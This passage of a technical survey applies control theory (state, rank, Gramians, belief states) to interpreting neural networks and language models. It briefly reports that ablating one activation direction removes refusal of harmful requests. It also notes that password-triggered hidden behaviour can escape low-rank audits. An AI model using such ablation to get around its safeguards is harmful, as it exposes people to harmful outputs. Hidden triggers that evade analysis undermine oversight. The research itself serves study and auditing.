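The two networks' outputs match only at a delay of two steps. They differ after one or three steps, so an outside observer who could read them at other times would also be able to tell the networks apart. But for any chosen delay, He and colleagues can build a feed-forward network that matches any recurrent network in their class at that delay, by using a separate copy of the units for each step.

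### The information distance

He and colleagues generalised from this pair to any claim that a quantity computed from a mechanism exceeds a threshold. They defined a certificate as a rule for when to stop experimenting and assert the claim, with a fixed limit, such as 5%, on the chance of asserting it when it is false. Whether a certificate is possible and how many trials it needs depend on a number they call the information distance, D*.

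1. Take a rival mechanism for which the claim is false, and one possible experiment. Calculate how strongly one result favours the true mechanism over the rival, on average. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two mechanisms give to the result.) It is zero if both predict the same results equally often.
2. Average this over all the experiments in a plan, weighting each by its share of the trials.
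3. Find the rival with the lowest average, which is the hardest one to rule out.
4. Choose the plan that makes this lowest average as high as possible. The result is D*.

D* is zero for the claim that φ is positive when an experimenter can use only inputs and outputs at the chosen delay. Whenever D* is zero, no certificate can confirm a claim with probability above its permitted error rate, α, however long the experiment runs. If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average, or about 3/D* when α is 5%.

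For example, suppose the claim is that an intervention works more than 90% of the time, and its true success rate is 95%. The nearest rival is a mechanism in which it works exactly 90% of the time. D* is then 0.0167, and the minimum is about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum is about 5,200. A gap one-fifth the size requires about 29 times as many trials, because the number of trials grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap.

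For some quantities, a claim can be hard to certify even when the value is well above the threshold. To compute φ, one selects the cut that does the least damage per connection and reports that cut's total damage. A tiny change in the mechanism can switch the selection to a cut of a different size, which makes φ jump. In one network with four equally reliable units, φ is 1.13 bits, but an arbitrarily small loss of reliability in one unit lowers it to 0.33 bits. Near such a jump, the effort needed to certify a claim grows without limit, because the experimenter must establish which side of the jump the mechanism is on. Among 5,241 true claims about random networks, the effort required at the 99th percentile was 880 times the median.

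D* depends on the true mechanism, which is unknown, so in practice the experimenter needs a pilot study to estimate D*. An experiment can reach the minimum cost only in the limit of a very small error rate. At a 5% error rate, the median costs in He and colleagues' tests were within a factor of 20 of the minimum. The theory also assumes that the true mechanism is one of a specified set. In their simulations, the design that was most precise under an assumed model was the worst at detecting that the model was wrong.

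### Equal accuracy from different attention heads

He and colleagues applied the same approach to circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task inside a trained network. In one task, the prompt describes Mary and John going to a store and John giving a drink to someone, and the model should continue with "Mary". They also ran a prompt in which Mary gives the drink, and copied the outputs of some attention heads at the last token from that run into the run on the first prompt. The swap succeeded if the model then preferred "John". They defined circuit size as the number of heads in the smallest set whose swap succeeded more than 90% of the time.

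Researchers trained Pythia-160m, a small language model, ten times with different random seeds. All ten versions are 91% to 99% accurate on this task. The circuit has one head in two versions, two heads in four and three heads in three. In the tenth version, no pair is enough, and the smallest set that a search found has five heads. Swapping the best single head succeeds on 99.4% of prompts in one version and 23.6% in another. Circuits also changed during training. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

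Circuit size also varied among thirty small recurrent networks that could all tell with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. Ten had circuits of two hidden units, nineteen had three and one had four.

So training does find different solutions, but these experiments are weaker evidence than the matched pair about what *complete* behaviour leaves undetermined, because accuracy is a small part of behaviour. Two models that are both 97% accurate can make different mistakes and assign different probabilities to every token, and comparing all their logits might well distinguish them. The results do show that a test score is a poor guide to mechanism. The circuit size also depends on the 90% threshold and on the decision to swap only whole heads at the last token.

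Researchers usually estimate a circuit's success rate from a batch of prompts and accept the estimate. In GPT-2 small and five similar models, this method produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates produced no such errors in 3,600 audits.

### Certifying claims in larger language models

He and colleagues then tested whether they could predict costs. They used seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, small by current standards, on three tasks, which were the one about names, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for candidate sets of heads and estimated in a pilot study how well the sets worked. They registered claims that "at most k heads suffice", each with a predicted cost, before running new experiments on the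 live model.

They audited 223 claims and certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted 80% range for 89% of the certified claims. Every certified set also passed on a separate sample of prompts. Failing to certify the other three claims doesn't show that they are false.

The certificates took 340,000 live interventions in total, but the search and pilot had already used 8 million on stored activations. Showing that no smaller circuit exists takes much more computation than showing that one circuit works, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Excluding all single heads took about a thousand interventions per model, and excluding all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. In six of the sixteen combinations of model and task, finding a working circuit and ruling out smaller ones established the exact minimum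 circuit size. Recalling capitals takes two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the smaller and larger models in the same family, although all three models are at least 99.9% accurate.

The same method works for claims about refusal. In the five models that refuse most harmful requests, He and colleagues removed one direction from the activations by subtracting each activation vector's component along a fixed line. The models had refused 65% to 91% of harmful requests, and afterwards they refused at most 1.4%. It took 120 to 200 live queries to certify that removing some single direction stops a model from refusing more than 90% of such requests.

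All these certificates apply to specific interventions on prompts drawn from a specified collection. They don't show that the chosen heads have the same function on other text, or that a list of heads explains the computation. Having the weights makes such experiments easier, but they are still needed because there are too many possible prompts to check every one.

### What partial recordings leave open

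Recording some of the interior doesn't always help. He and colleagues considered a version of the four-unit recurrent system where an experimenter can set the starting state and record three of the units one step later. The fourth unit's reliability has no effect on the other three within one step, so the data are the same whatever its value. In one case, values of φ from 0 to 1.13 bits all fit the data. Any valid 95% interval must then be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however many trials the experimenter runs. For comparison, φ cannot exceed 1.21 bits in a system this size.

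Recording the same three units for two steps would solve this problem, because by then the fourth unit has influenced them. With two hidden units, longer recordings are not enough. A unit's fidelity is 0 if it is right half the time and 1 if it is always right. In a five-unit system where every unit reads all the others, recordings of the three visible units depend on the two hidden fidelities only through their product. Fidelities of 0.4 and 0.8 give the same recordings as 0.5 and 0.64, however long they run. The single leaking tank had a similar ambiguity, since its impulse response fixed the product of B and C but neither number alone.

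For the tank, the ambiguity was only a choice of units. Here the fidelities are properties of separate parts, and two systems with identical recordings can have different fidelities. The experimenter can detect the difference by setting one hidden unit directly, once in each trial, and then recording the visible units.

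## Estimating a language model's state from its outputs

Someone who can query a language model but can't read its activations can still try to construct a state for it. They can use the same method as for linear systems and tabulate how different pasts affect the future. For a language model, a past is an opening text and a future is a possible continuation. Zhilin Yang and colleagues described the simplest case, in which the future is a single token, in 2017.

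### The width of the last layer

A language model's last layer produces a list of numbers, and the model computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of them, with weights that depend on the token but not on the text. In GPT-2 small, the last layer produces 768 numbers and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The model's list of logits is therefore always a weighted sum of the same 768 lists, each about 50,000 numbers long, so most lists of that length can never occur as logits.

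Because of this limit, an experimenter can measure the model's width from its outputs. If the experimenter puts the logits for 1,000 varied texts in a table with one row per text, the table's rank will be 768, and adding more texts will not raise it. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) derives a similar limit for probabilities. This is useful because most services that sell access to a model return probabilities or their logarithms. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) shows that an outsider can use logits to find a model's width even when its weights are secret.

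The width says little about memory, because it doesn't limit how the 768 numbers depend on the text. For that we need longer futures.

### The extended logit matrix

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) define a larger table, the extended logit matrix. It has a row for each opening text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. To fill in an entry, they join the opening to the continuation, run the model on the result, and record the *centred* logit of the column's next token, which is that token's logit minus the average over the vocabulary.

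For example, a model might keep track of a lamp and a fan. "Click" means someone has pressed the lamp's switch. The only possible next tokens are "on" and "off". The table shows the centred logits for "on", and those for "off" are their negatives.

| Opening | "The lamp is now" | "Click. The lamp is now" | "The fan is now" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: "The lamp is on. The fan is on." | 2 | −2 | 2 |
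| B: "The lamp is on. The fan is off." | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| C: "The lamp may be on. The fan is off." | 1 | −1 | −2 |

A centred logit of 2 means a 98% probability of "on", and 1 means 88%. Row C is 0.75 times row B minus 0.25 times row A, so the rank is 2. Two numbers are enough to predict what follows any of these openings. They could be one for the lamp and one for the fan, or the sum and difference of those two.

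As in a Hankel matrix, each row shows what one past implies for every future, and the rank is the number of state variables. Moving text from the end of the past to the start of the future also leaves the entry unchanged. For example, opening A plus "Click." followed by "The lamp is now" is the same text as opening A followed by "Click. The lamp is now".

Unlike the inputs of a linear system, texts can't be added together. No text corresponds to 0.75B − 0.25A, so the relation holds only between the model's outputs. The rank is also not exact, as with a noisy record of a linear system, so we have to measure how well a table of lower rank can approximate the real one.

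The entries are logits because probabilities would need far more state variables. Suppose every text is 20 random bits followed by a copy of them. A table of the probability of each possible copy after each opening has a 1 where the two match and a 0 everywhere else, so its rank is 2^20, or about a million. With logits, 21 state variables can approximate this behaviour as closely as we like, using one for each bit and one that stays constant. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, observe that real models resemble this example. The likely continuations of two randomly chosen openings hardly overlap, so the rows of a probability table have almost no linear relations between them.

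A narrow last layer doesn't guarantee that the extended matrix has low rank. Suppose the last layer is one number wide, and that number is 1 if the continuation exactly repeats the opening and 0 otherwise. The single-token table has rank 1, but the rank of the extended matrix is the number of possible openings.

### Input-switched affine networks

If the extended matrix has rank d exactly, a simple recurrent model can reproduce all the language model's predictions. Its state x is a list of d numbers, and every token z in the vocabulary has its own matrix A_z:

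x(t) = A_z x(t−1), where z is the token at position t

centred logits for the next token = B x(t), up to a constant added to all of them

Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed this design in 2017 as a recurrent network that would be easy to interpret, and called it an input-switched affine network. The input selects the matrix that multiplies the state, as it does in the systems covered by the theorem about fading responses. The difference is that each output token becomes the next input.

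Golowich and colleagues proved that a language model for texts of a fixed length can take this form with d state variables if and only if its extended matrices all have rank at most d. There is one extended matrix for each way of dividing the text into a past and a future. Their version lets the network's matrices depend on the position in the text as well as the token. A network with fixed matrices can produce the same model, but this may multiply the number of state variables by the number of positions. The construction below treats "Click." as one token and ignores text length.

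1. Choose d openings whose rows can produce all the others as weighted sums. Here A and B will do.
2. Add a token to each chosen opening, and write the new row as a weighted sum of the chosen rows. Adding "Click." to A turns the lamp off and leaves the fan on, which gives −2, 2, 2, or −1 times row B. Adding it to B gives −1 times row A. These weights form the matrix for "Click."
3. Use the chosen openings' own next-token logits as B, the output matrix.

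Opening C has the state (−0.25, 0.75), meaning −0.25 of A and 0.75 of B. "Click." changes this to (−0.75, 0.25), which correctly gives −1 for the lamp and −2 for the fan. Ho's algorithm finds the transition rule of a linear system in much the same way, by comparing a table with a shifted copy of itself.

The proof in the other direction needs centred logits. A log probability is the logit minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, and that logarithm isn't a linear function of the state. Centring instead subtracts the average logit, which is linear in the state. In the experiments, centring made little difference.

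### Measurements on real models

There are far too many possible texts to fill in the whole matrix. Golowich and colleagues used tables with about 10,000 openings and 10,000 continuations for their main measurements. They took 200-character passages from a dataset, cut each at a random point, and used the first part of some as openings and the last part of others as continuations. Most of the joined texts therefore change subject abruptly. For each continuation, they kept only the 50 most likely next tokens, which gives about 5 billion entries. In smaller tables, keeping 200 tokens or 50 random ones gave similar results.

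The experiments covered OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, a Llama and a Gemma model with about 1 billion parameters each, and Mamba-1.4b, which uses modified linear state equations instead of attention. The texts came from Wikipedia, scientific papers, program code, mathematics and web pages.

In every trained model, the singular values followed a power law, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i^(−α). The squared error of the best rank-r approximation is the sum of the squares of all singular values after the r-th. If α is above 1/2, this sum stays bounded as the table grows, so a fixed number of state variables can achieve any given relative error. If α is below 1/2, the number needed for a small error grows in proportion to the table's size. The trained models had exponents between 0.53 and 0.58, while OLMo-1b had 0.37 before training.

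These exponents are barely above the threshold, so the number of state variables needed, though fixed, can still be enormous. If the power law continued forever, halving the remaining squared error would take about 300 times as many variables with OLMo-1b's exponent of 0.561, and about 15,000 times as many with OLMo-7b's exponent of 0.536. The fitted exponent also tends to fall slightly as the tables grow. Golowich and colleagues suggest that this is because the unusually large first few singular values then have less influence on the fit. They expect the power law to hold for much larger tables, but a small further decline would take OLMo-7b's exponent below the threshold.

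They also measured how much the low-rank tables' predictions differed from the model's. For OLMo-7b, this error followed a power law for ranks from 5 to 500, and tables with up to 16 times fewer entries gave nearly the same curve.

A good fit to a simple curve is weak evidence on its own. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) studied a different pattern, how the logits for one text decline from the most likely token to the least likely. Including more tokens improved the fit for both language models and random numbers, so the study uses the slope to tell them apart. The untrained OLMo-1b provides a similar check for the extended matrix. Its approximation error fell as the rank increased, but it didn't follow a power law that stayed the same as the matrix grew.

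Golowich and colleagues measured OLMo-1b at several points in its training to find out when the structure appears, using about 4,000 openings and 4,000 continuations. The approximation error dropped sharply early on, then rose slowly to its final value. The researchers left the cause as an open question, but perhaps the network learns broad patterns first and later adds finer distinctions that need more state variables.

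### Relations between texts

In the lamp example, the weights 0.75 and −0.25 predict row C for every continuation. If real models have a small linear state, weights that predict a row for one set of continuations should also predict it for others. Golowich and colleagues tested this by shuffling all the tokens among their continuations to produce nonsense. They approximated the tables for the ordinary and nonsense continuations separately, with ranks from 10 to 322, and compared the linear relations between openings in the two. The relations overlapped far more than they would by chance.

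They also overlapped between every pair of trained models, including Mamba and the transformers. The overlap with the untrained network was much smaller, though still slightly above chance. Golowich and colleagues suggest that even a transformer with random weights gives similar outputs for texts that share most of their tokens.

Some of the relations are easy to interpret. The row for a passage about a Nigerian airstrip was closest to the row for an opening that described a Canadian military airfield. Other matches were less obvious, such as the one between a text about airline deregulation and a text about a political party's ties to Green parties.

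In a further test, they fitted weights that expressed one opening as a sum of many others, and used the same weights to predict the next 15 tokens. The total error was about a quarter of the error with weights fitted only to the first next-token logits. So the relations aren't just a consequence of the narrow last layer.

### Learning the state from queries

A small state can still be hard to discover. For example, each text might consist of random bits followed by a final bit that usually shows whether an odd number of ones fell in certain secret positions. A model of these texts only has to remember whether the count so far is odd or even. But cryptographers assume that no efficient method can find the secret positions from any number of sample texts.

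Someone who can choose the texts can easily find the secret positions by comparing the final bit's logits after a string of zeros with those after each string containing a single 1. The prediction flips exactly when the 1 is in a secret position.

Golowich and colleagues proved that queries are enough whenever the rank is exactly d. Their algorithm keeps a list of openings and continuations, samples new texts from the model, adds any that raise the table's rank, and stops when new samples no longer raise it. The number of queries grows only polynomially with d, the vocabulary size, the text length and the desired accuracy. The algorithm can miss parts of the state that matter only after very rare texts, so the theorem guarantees a recurrent model that is close to the original overall but not after every text.

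The December 2025 paper extends this to models whose rank is only approximately low. For d state variables, the theorem applies only if the average error in the logits is below about d^(−9.5), leaving aside other factors. When Golowich and colleagues measured OLMo2-1b on 4,000 openings and 4,000 continuations of up to 20 tokens, the error fell only as about d^(−0.1). At d = 100, d^(−9.5) is about 10^(−19) and d^(−0.1) is about 0.63, so the theorem does not yet apply to a model like OLMo2-1b. They list closing this gap as an open problem, along with using control theory to make language models safer.

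A simplified version of the algorithm produced readable text. When applied to a small language model trained on children's stories, with a rank of 4,000, it generated "there was a big house, where a family lived in the house".

### Network, language or sample

In *ReFoRM Reading Group* (2026), Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas ask whether the low rank is an artefact of the architecture, the model or the way of measuring error. The architecture alone doesn't produce it. A transformer can in principle have a very high extended rank, the untrained OLMo-1b has an exponent below the threshold, and Mamba's exponent is close to the transformers'. Training must therefore contribute, but Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas list the reason as an open question.

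The models may learn this structure from language itself. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, counted how often each token followed each of about 84,000 strings from the Pythia models' training data. Logits of rank 2,560, the width of one of these models, reproduced the counts more closely than any of the trained models did. At least for the next token, these samples of real text fit into a space with fairly few dimensions.

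Izzo notes that 84,000 strings is a small sample compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions a Pythia model makes during training. Some of the counts may also be easy to fit. Long strings that recur usually come from a longer duplicated passage, so the same token always follows them. Two numbers per string are enough to reproduce such counts for a vocabulary of any size, because the tokens can be placed around a circle and the two numbers can give the direction of the right one. The test also covers only the next token, so it doesn't show that language has a low extended rank.

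The overlap between models fits this explanation, but it could also come from the training method, since all of them learned to predict the next token from large collections of text. The relations also hold when the continuations are nonsense rather than language. A network would behave this way if it carried forward a rough summary of the opening and applied it to whatever came next. The low rank would then come from how trained networks process text.

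The choice of texts may matter even more. The openings were at most 200 characters long, and the continuations were fragments of unrelated articles, so the model's output after a continuation rarely depends on the opening's details. Continuations act like sensors in Kalman's theory, and these may leave much of the state unobserved. The output after a continuation such as "Repeat the text above, starting from the third word:" would depend on nearly every word of the opening. The number of state variables needed might then grow with the opening's length, as in the copying example. Smaller tables drawn from the same texts can't rule this out, because they contain the same kinds of continuation.

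Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. Suppose a model behaves normally unless the text contains a certain password. Its state must then record whether the password has appeared, but the table will not show this if none of the 10,000 openings contains the password. If one does, omitting the password's effect will add little to the average error, so a low-rank approximation may well discard it.

Training the same architecture on artificial text with a known, high extended rank would help show whether the low rank of ordinary models comes from the network or its data. If the network learned that text well and its rank rose to match, the low rank of ordinary models would probably come from language. If the network could learn only a low-rank imitation, the architecture or the training method would more likely be the cause. To test the effect of the sampled texts, researchers could keep the model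 fixed, lengthen the openings and use questions about details as continuations. If the rank needed for a given error kept rising, the small state found so far would mostly reflect the texts in the tables.

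## Looking for the state among a network's activations

Researchers who can read a network's activations can look for its state there instead of inferring it from the outputs. They can work out what an ideal predictor would have to remember and check whether the activations contain it. Or they can measure which patterns of activation the data produce and how strongly each pattern affects the output.

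### Belief states

Suppose a machine emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle. It has three hidden states, named Zero, One and Random after what it emits next. The machine is a hidden Markov model, meaning that its next token and next hidden state depend only on its current hidden state. Someone who knows how the machine works but starts watching at an unknown point can only assign probabilities to the hidden states, starting at one-third each.

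Now a 1 appears.

- Zero never emits 1, so it contributes nothing.
- One always emits 1, so it contributes 1/3. The machine would now be in Random.
- Random emits 1 half the time, so it contributes 1/6. The machine would now be in Zero.

The contributions add up to 1/2. Dividing each by this total gives a probability of 2/3 for Random and 1/3 for Zero. If a 0 comes next, the same steps give 1/2 for Zero and 1/2 for One.

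Researchers call such a list of probabilities a belief state. Each update multiplies the list by a matrix that depends on the token, as in an input-switched affine network, and then divides the result by the sum of its entries.

A belief state is a state in Kalman's sense, because it determines the probabilities of all future tokens. It can contain more information than is needed to predict the next token. After either 10 or 01, for example, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if that token is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case (100) and 0 in the second (010). A predictor that remembered only its latest probabilities for the next token would therefore fail one step later.

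### Reading belief states from a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models and looked for the belief states in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads and adds to. They used a linear probe, a regression that predicts the belief state from weighted sums of these numbers. A linear system's behaviour determines its state only up to a change of coordinates, so it makes sense to fit the probe's weights to the data.

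One source, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. The three probabilities in a belief state add to 1, so we can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. The probe found a plane in the 64-dimensional activations where the points formed nearly the same fractal. Its error fell as the network trained, and a probe fitted to 20% of the sequences also worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the sequences, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle, so it had not simply forced the activations into the expected shape.

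A second source emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 only if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. No single layer represented these states linearly, but the activations of all the layers together did. Distances between the true belief states explained 95% of the variation (R²) in distances between the represented ones, while differences in next-token probabilities explained only 31%.

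Good prediction doesn't require a linear representation, however. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights chosen by hand by Rick Goldstein, that predicts the same two-random-bits source perfectly but does not represent the belief states linearly. The linear geometry is therefore a property of the solutions that training found, and a failed linear probe doesn't prove that a network lacks the information.

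Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can attend to earlier positions, so its activations at the current position need not contain the whole state. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as moving information within the space of belief states and so building their geometry.

### Separate belief states for separate sources

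A belief state that covers several hidden sources running side by side gets very large. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues combined five independent sources, each with a three-number state, into a single stream with 432 possible tokens. Nothing in the data marked which part of a token came from which source. The joint belief state has 3^5 = 243 numbers, which vary in 242 dimensions because their total is fixed. Five separate belief states need only two dimensions each, or ten in total.

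After training, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variation in the activations. Separate belief states would need 10 dimensions to reach that level, and a joint belief state would need 135. The representations of the sources occupied roughly perpendicular subspaces. Larger transformers with room for the joint belief state gave similar results. Recurrent networks also came closer to separate belief states than to a joint one, although the pattern was less clear in the larger recurrent networks.

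A linear system that reproduced the probabilities of whole sequences would need all 243 numbers, because it cannot multiply two state variables. If one source is in a certain state with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.4, the chance of both is the product, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. So the smallest linear realization can be much bigger than the state a nonlinear network needs.

The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, which makes the belief states about different sources depend on each other. Keeping them separate loses information that would improve predictions. The transformers' activations still occupied about ten dimensions early in training, and slowly expanded beyond that only when more tokens were replaced. A trained network's activations may therefore lack part of the ideal predictor's state, especially early in training.

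### Comparison with untrained networks

A probe can also succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with training. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained two-layer transformers on sources with four hidden states until they predicted almost as well as possible. The table shows how far the probes' estimates were from the true belief states. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so lower is better.)

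| How well tokens reveal the hidden state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four tokens alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Poorly | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference. A network with random weights still mixes recent tokens into its activations, and here the last four tokens are nearly enough to work out the belief state. The probe can do the rest. (The errors in the bottom row are small because uninformative tokens hardly change the belief state.)

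The same study got better evidence by changing the activations. It replaced the network's activation at one position with the average activation associated with one hidden state. When tokens revealed the hidden state well, this reduced the divergence between the network's prediction and that state's true token probabilities from 0.785 to 0.323. Using the average for a wrong state increased the divergence to 0.938. When tokens revealed little, the effect was no longer specific to the state.

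### Pretrained language models

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, prompted twelve ordinary language models with long sequences from hidden Markov models. Without further training, the models' predictions usually approached the best possible ones as the prompts got longer. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a linear probe with enough dimensions recovered the belief state almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards.

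To test whether the model used this information, they swapped activations between runs, much as He and colleagues did with attention heads. Replacing the activation at the latest position in a later layer switched the prediction to suit the other sequence, even when they changed only the directions that the probe read. But for a source with noisy tokens and slowly changing hidden states, replacing the activation in the earliest layers didn't switch the prediction, although the probe already worked well there. This is probably because later attention layers can still read the original sequence at earlier positions.

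The belief state was also just one of several candidates. Dai and colleagues compared internal quantities from several algorithms and found that changing a prediction based on a short window of recent tokens was the most consistently effective. They concluded that the models approximate the ideal update without computing it step by step. A one-layer transformer trained on a single source predicted almost exactly this way, with output weights that nearly matched those of the best linear predictor from the last eight tokens. A short window is often enough to approximate the belief state, so a probe can find the belief state in a network that never computes it recursively.

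In OLMo-2-1B the probe worked, but even replacing the whole activation failed to produce the right prediction. At the last layer, a full replacement gives the output the model would have produced for the other sequence, so a failure there means the model's prediction for that sequence was poor, even though its activations contained enough information for a better prediction.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) found a similar gap in models trained to choose among three flights. Probes could read the probabilities before and after an update, but errors in these probabilities did not significantly predict errors in the choices. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the probabilities are irrelevant.

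All these sources are artificial, and nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden state to text generated by a language model. While the model wrote 400,000 short documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions at each token. The directions were arranged in a ring, with a 5% chance of moving to a neighbouring direction at each token. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on the text alone. A probe predicted the ideal belief state from this transformer's activations with an R² of 0.49.

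The comparison model was trained on text in which the hidden state could jump to any of the other seven, and its R² on the same documents was 0.41. So most of the probe's R² came from differences between the eight kinds of text, and only about 0.08 came from how they followed each other. The average activations for the eight states gave clearer evidence of the ring. Jerpelea measured how well they fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders, and the true order fitted best. This test used only text from before the first switch, because averages over later text could include traces of the neighbouring state, which could produce a ring on their own.

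In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, an existing model not trained for this purpose. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson searched for groups of features whose combined activity formed a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent, as belief states do, and picked 13 candidates. In five of them, position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test.

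Only one of the five groups also had support from an experiment that pushed the activations towards a chosen corner. Its corners seemed to correspond to first-, second- and third-person text, but an automated judge could not reliably recognise the second-person corner. The group scored 0.42 in this experiment, compared with 0.36 for one of the random groups. This is weak evidence for a belief state, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

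### Gramians

Looking for belief states requires a hypothesis about what the network should remember, but control theory has a way to search without one. Kalman's rank tests don't measure how strong an effect is, so engineers measure that with matrices called Gramians. For a constant linear system, the controllability Gramian adds up the squared effects of a unit pulse on the state over time. The observability Gramian adds up the squared outputs that each initial state produces.

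For the leaking tank, both Gramians are 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … = 4/3. If we measure the water in millilitres instead of litres, the controllability Gramian becomes a million times larger and the observability Gramian a million times smaller, but their product stays the same. With more state variables, the eigenvalues of the product do not depend on the coordinates, and their square roots are the singular values of the infinite Hankel matrix. Engineers often simplify a system by dropping the directions with small singular values.

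*Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) adapted this to networks that classify images, treating depth as time. The calculation for each layer is as follows.

1. Run the network on N inputs and record the layer's activations h. The reachability Gramian Gc is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ, where μ is the mean activation and ᵀ means transpose. Statisticians call this the covariance matrix.
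2. For each input, calculate the matrix J of derivatives of every logit with respect to every activation in the layer. The observability Gramian Go is the average of JᵀJ.
3. Combine them as Gc^(1/2) Go Gc^(1/2), where Gc^(1/2) is the matrix that gives Gc when multiplied by itself.
4. Count how many of the largest eigenvalues are needed to reach 99.99% of the total.

Suppose three units vary independently and have separate effects on the output.

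| Unit | Variance | Squared effect on the output | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

If we chose units by variance alone, we would keep units 1 and 2, and if we chose them by effect alone, we would keep units 1 and 3. With the combined measure, we keep only unit 1. The units resemble the first three of the four tanks, except that the input barely affects unit 3, whereas it doesn't affect the third tank at all. As in the linear case, mixing the units and compensating in the next layer changes the eigenvalues of the separate Gramians but not the combined eigenvalues.

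Like a low-rank table of logits, the combined measure depends on the sample of inputs, so it can miss the effect of a rare trigger. Derivatives measure only the effects of small changes.

### Compressing two image classifiers

Hamadouche and Hussain applied the method to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network for each dataset had four hidden layers.

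| What the count is based on | MNIST, by layer | MNIST total | CIFAR-10, by layer | CIFAR-10 total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All units | 256, 256, 256, 256 | 1,024 | 2,048, 1,024, 1,024, 512 | 4,608 |
| Reachability | 251, 249, 250, 248 | 998 | 2,035, 769, 1,012, 503 | 4,319 |
| Observability | 218, 218, 215, 10 | 661 | 765, 923, 501, 10 | 2,199 |
| Both combined | 114, 90, 63, 10 | 277 | 410, 521, 398, 10 | 1,339 |

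The totals are sums over all layers, although the state at any one depth is a single layer's activations. The final values of 10 follow from the design, because there are ten logits and each is a weighted sum of the last layer's activations.

Hamadouche and Hussain then trained new networks from scratch, using the combined counts as layer widths. Accuracy fell from 96.60% to 95.45% on MNIST and from 54.45% to 54.44% on CIFAR-10, where the difference is one image out of 10,000. The new networks have 73% and 83% fewer trained parameters, respectively.

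These results show that networks of this size can learn the tasks, but not that the original networks used only 277 or 1,339 directions. Perhaps any network of similar size would do as well. One could test whether the Gramians gave good widths by training networks of equal size with widths chosen without them. For MNIST, four layers of 97 units would have almost the same number of parameters. The study doesn't include this comparison.

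Another of its experiments does test the original networks by keeping their weights, restricting each layer's activations to the selected directions, and adding back the mean.

| Network | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 96.60% | 54.45% |
| Original, restricted to the selected directions | 96.00% | 53.71% |
| Original, with units removed to match the new widths | 34.50% | 11.40% |
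| The same, after further training | 91.75% | 55.22% |
| New network with the selected widths | 95.45% | 54.44% |

The original networks keep most of their accuracy when restricted to about 30% of their dimensions. Their outputs change more than the accuracy suggests, since the average error in their probabilities, measured by cross-entropy, rises from 0.20 to 0.25 on MNIST and from 1.74 to 1.92 on CIFAR-10. Restricting the same networks to an equal number of random directions, or of the directions with the most variance, could show how much of the success is due to the Gramians.

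Removing individual units does far more damage than removing directions, partly because it also removes the units' mean activations. Another reason may be that the useful directions are spread across many units, as the water in tank 1 was after the change of coordinates.

### A network with four hidden units

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) proposed a similar analysis for a single input at a time. One example is a network with one input x, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output y. Moon calculated its derivatives at x = 0.5 and treated all four hidden units as one state. In the table, the "direct" column gives derivatives with the other hidden units held fixed, as in Moon's calculation. The "total" column, calculated from the same weights, also includes effects on y that pass through layer 2.

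| Unit | Effect of x on the unit | Direct effect on y | Total effect on y | Moon's importance score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 1, unit 1 | 0.740 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.191 |
| Layer 1, unit 2 | −0.238 | 0 | −0.371 | 0.020 |
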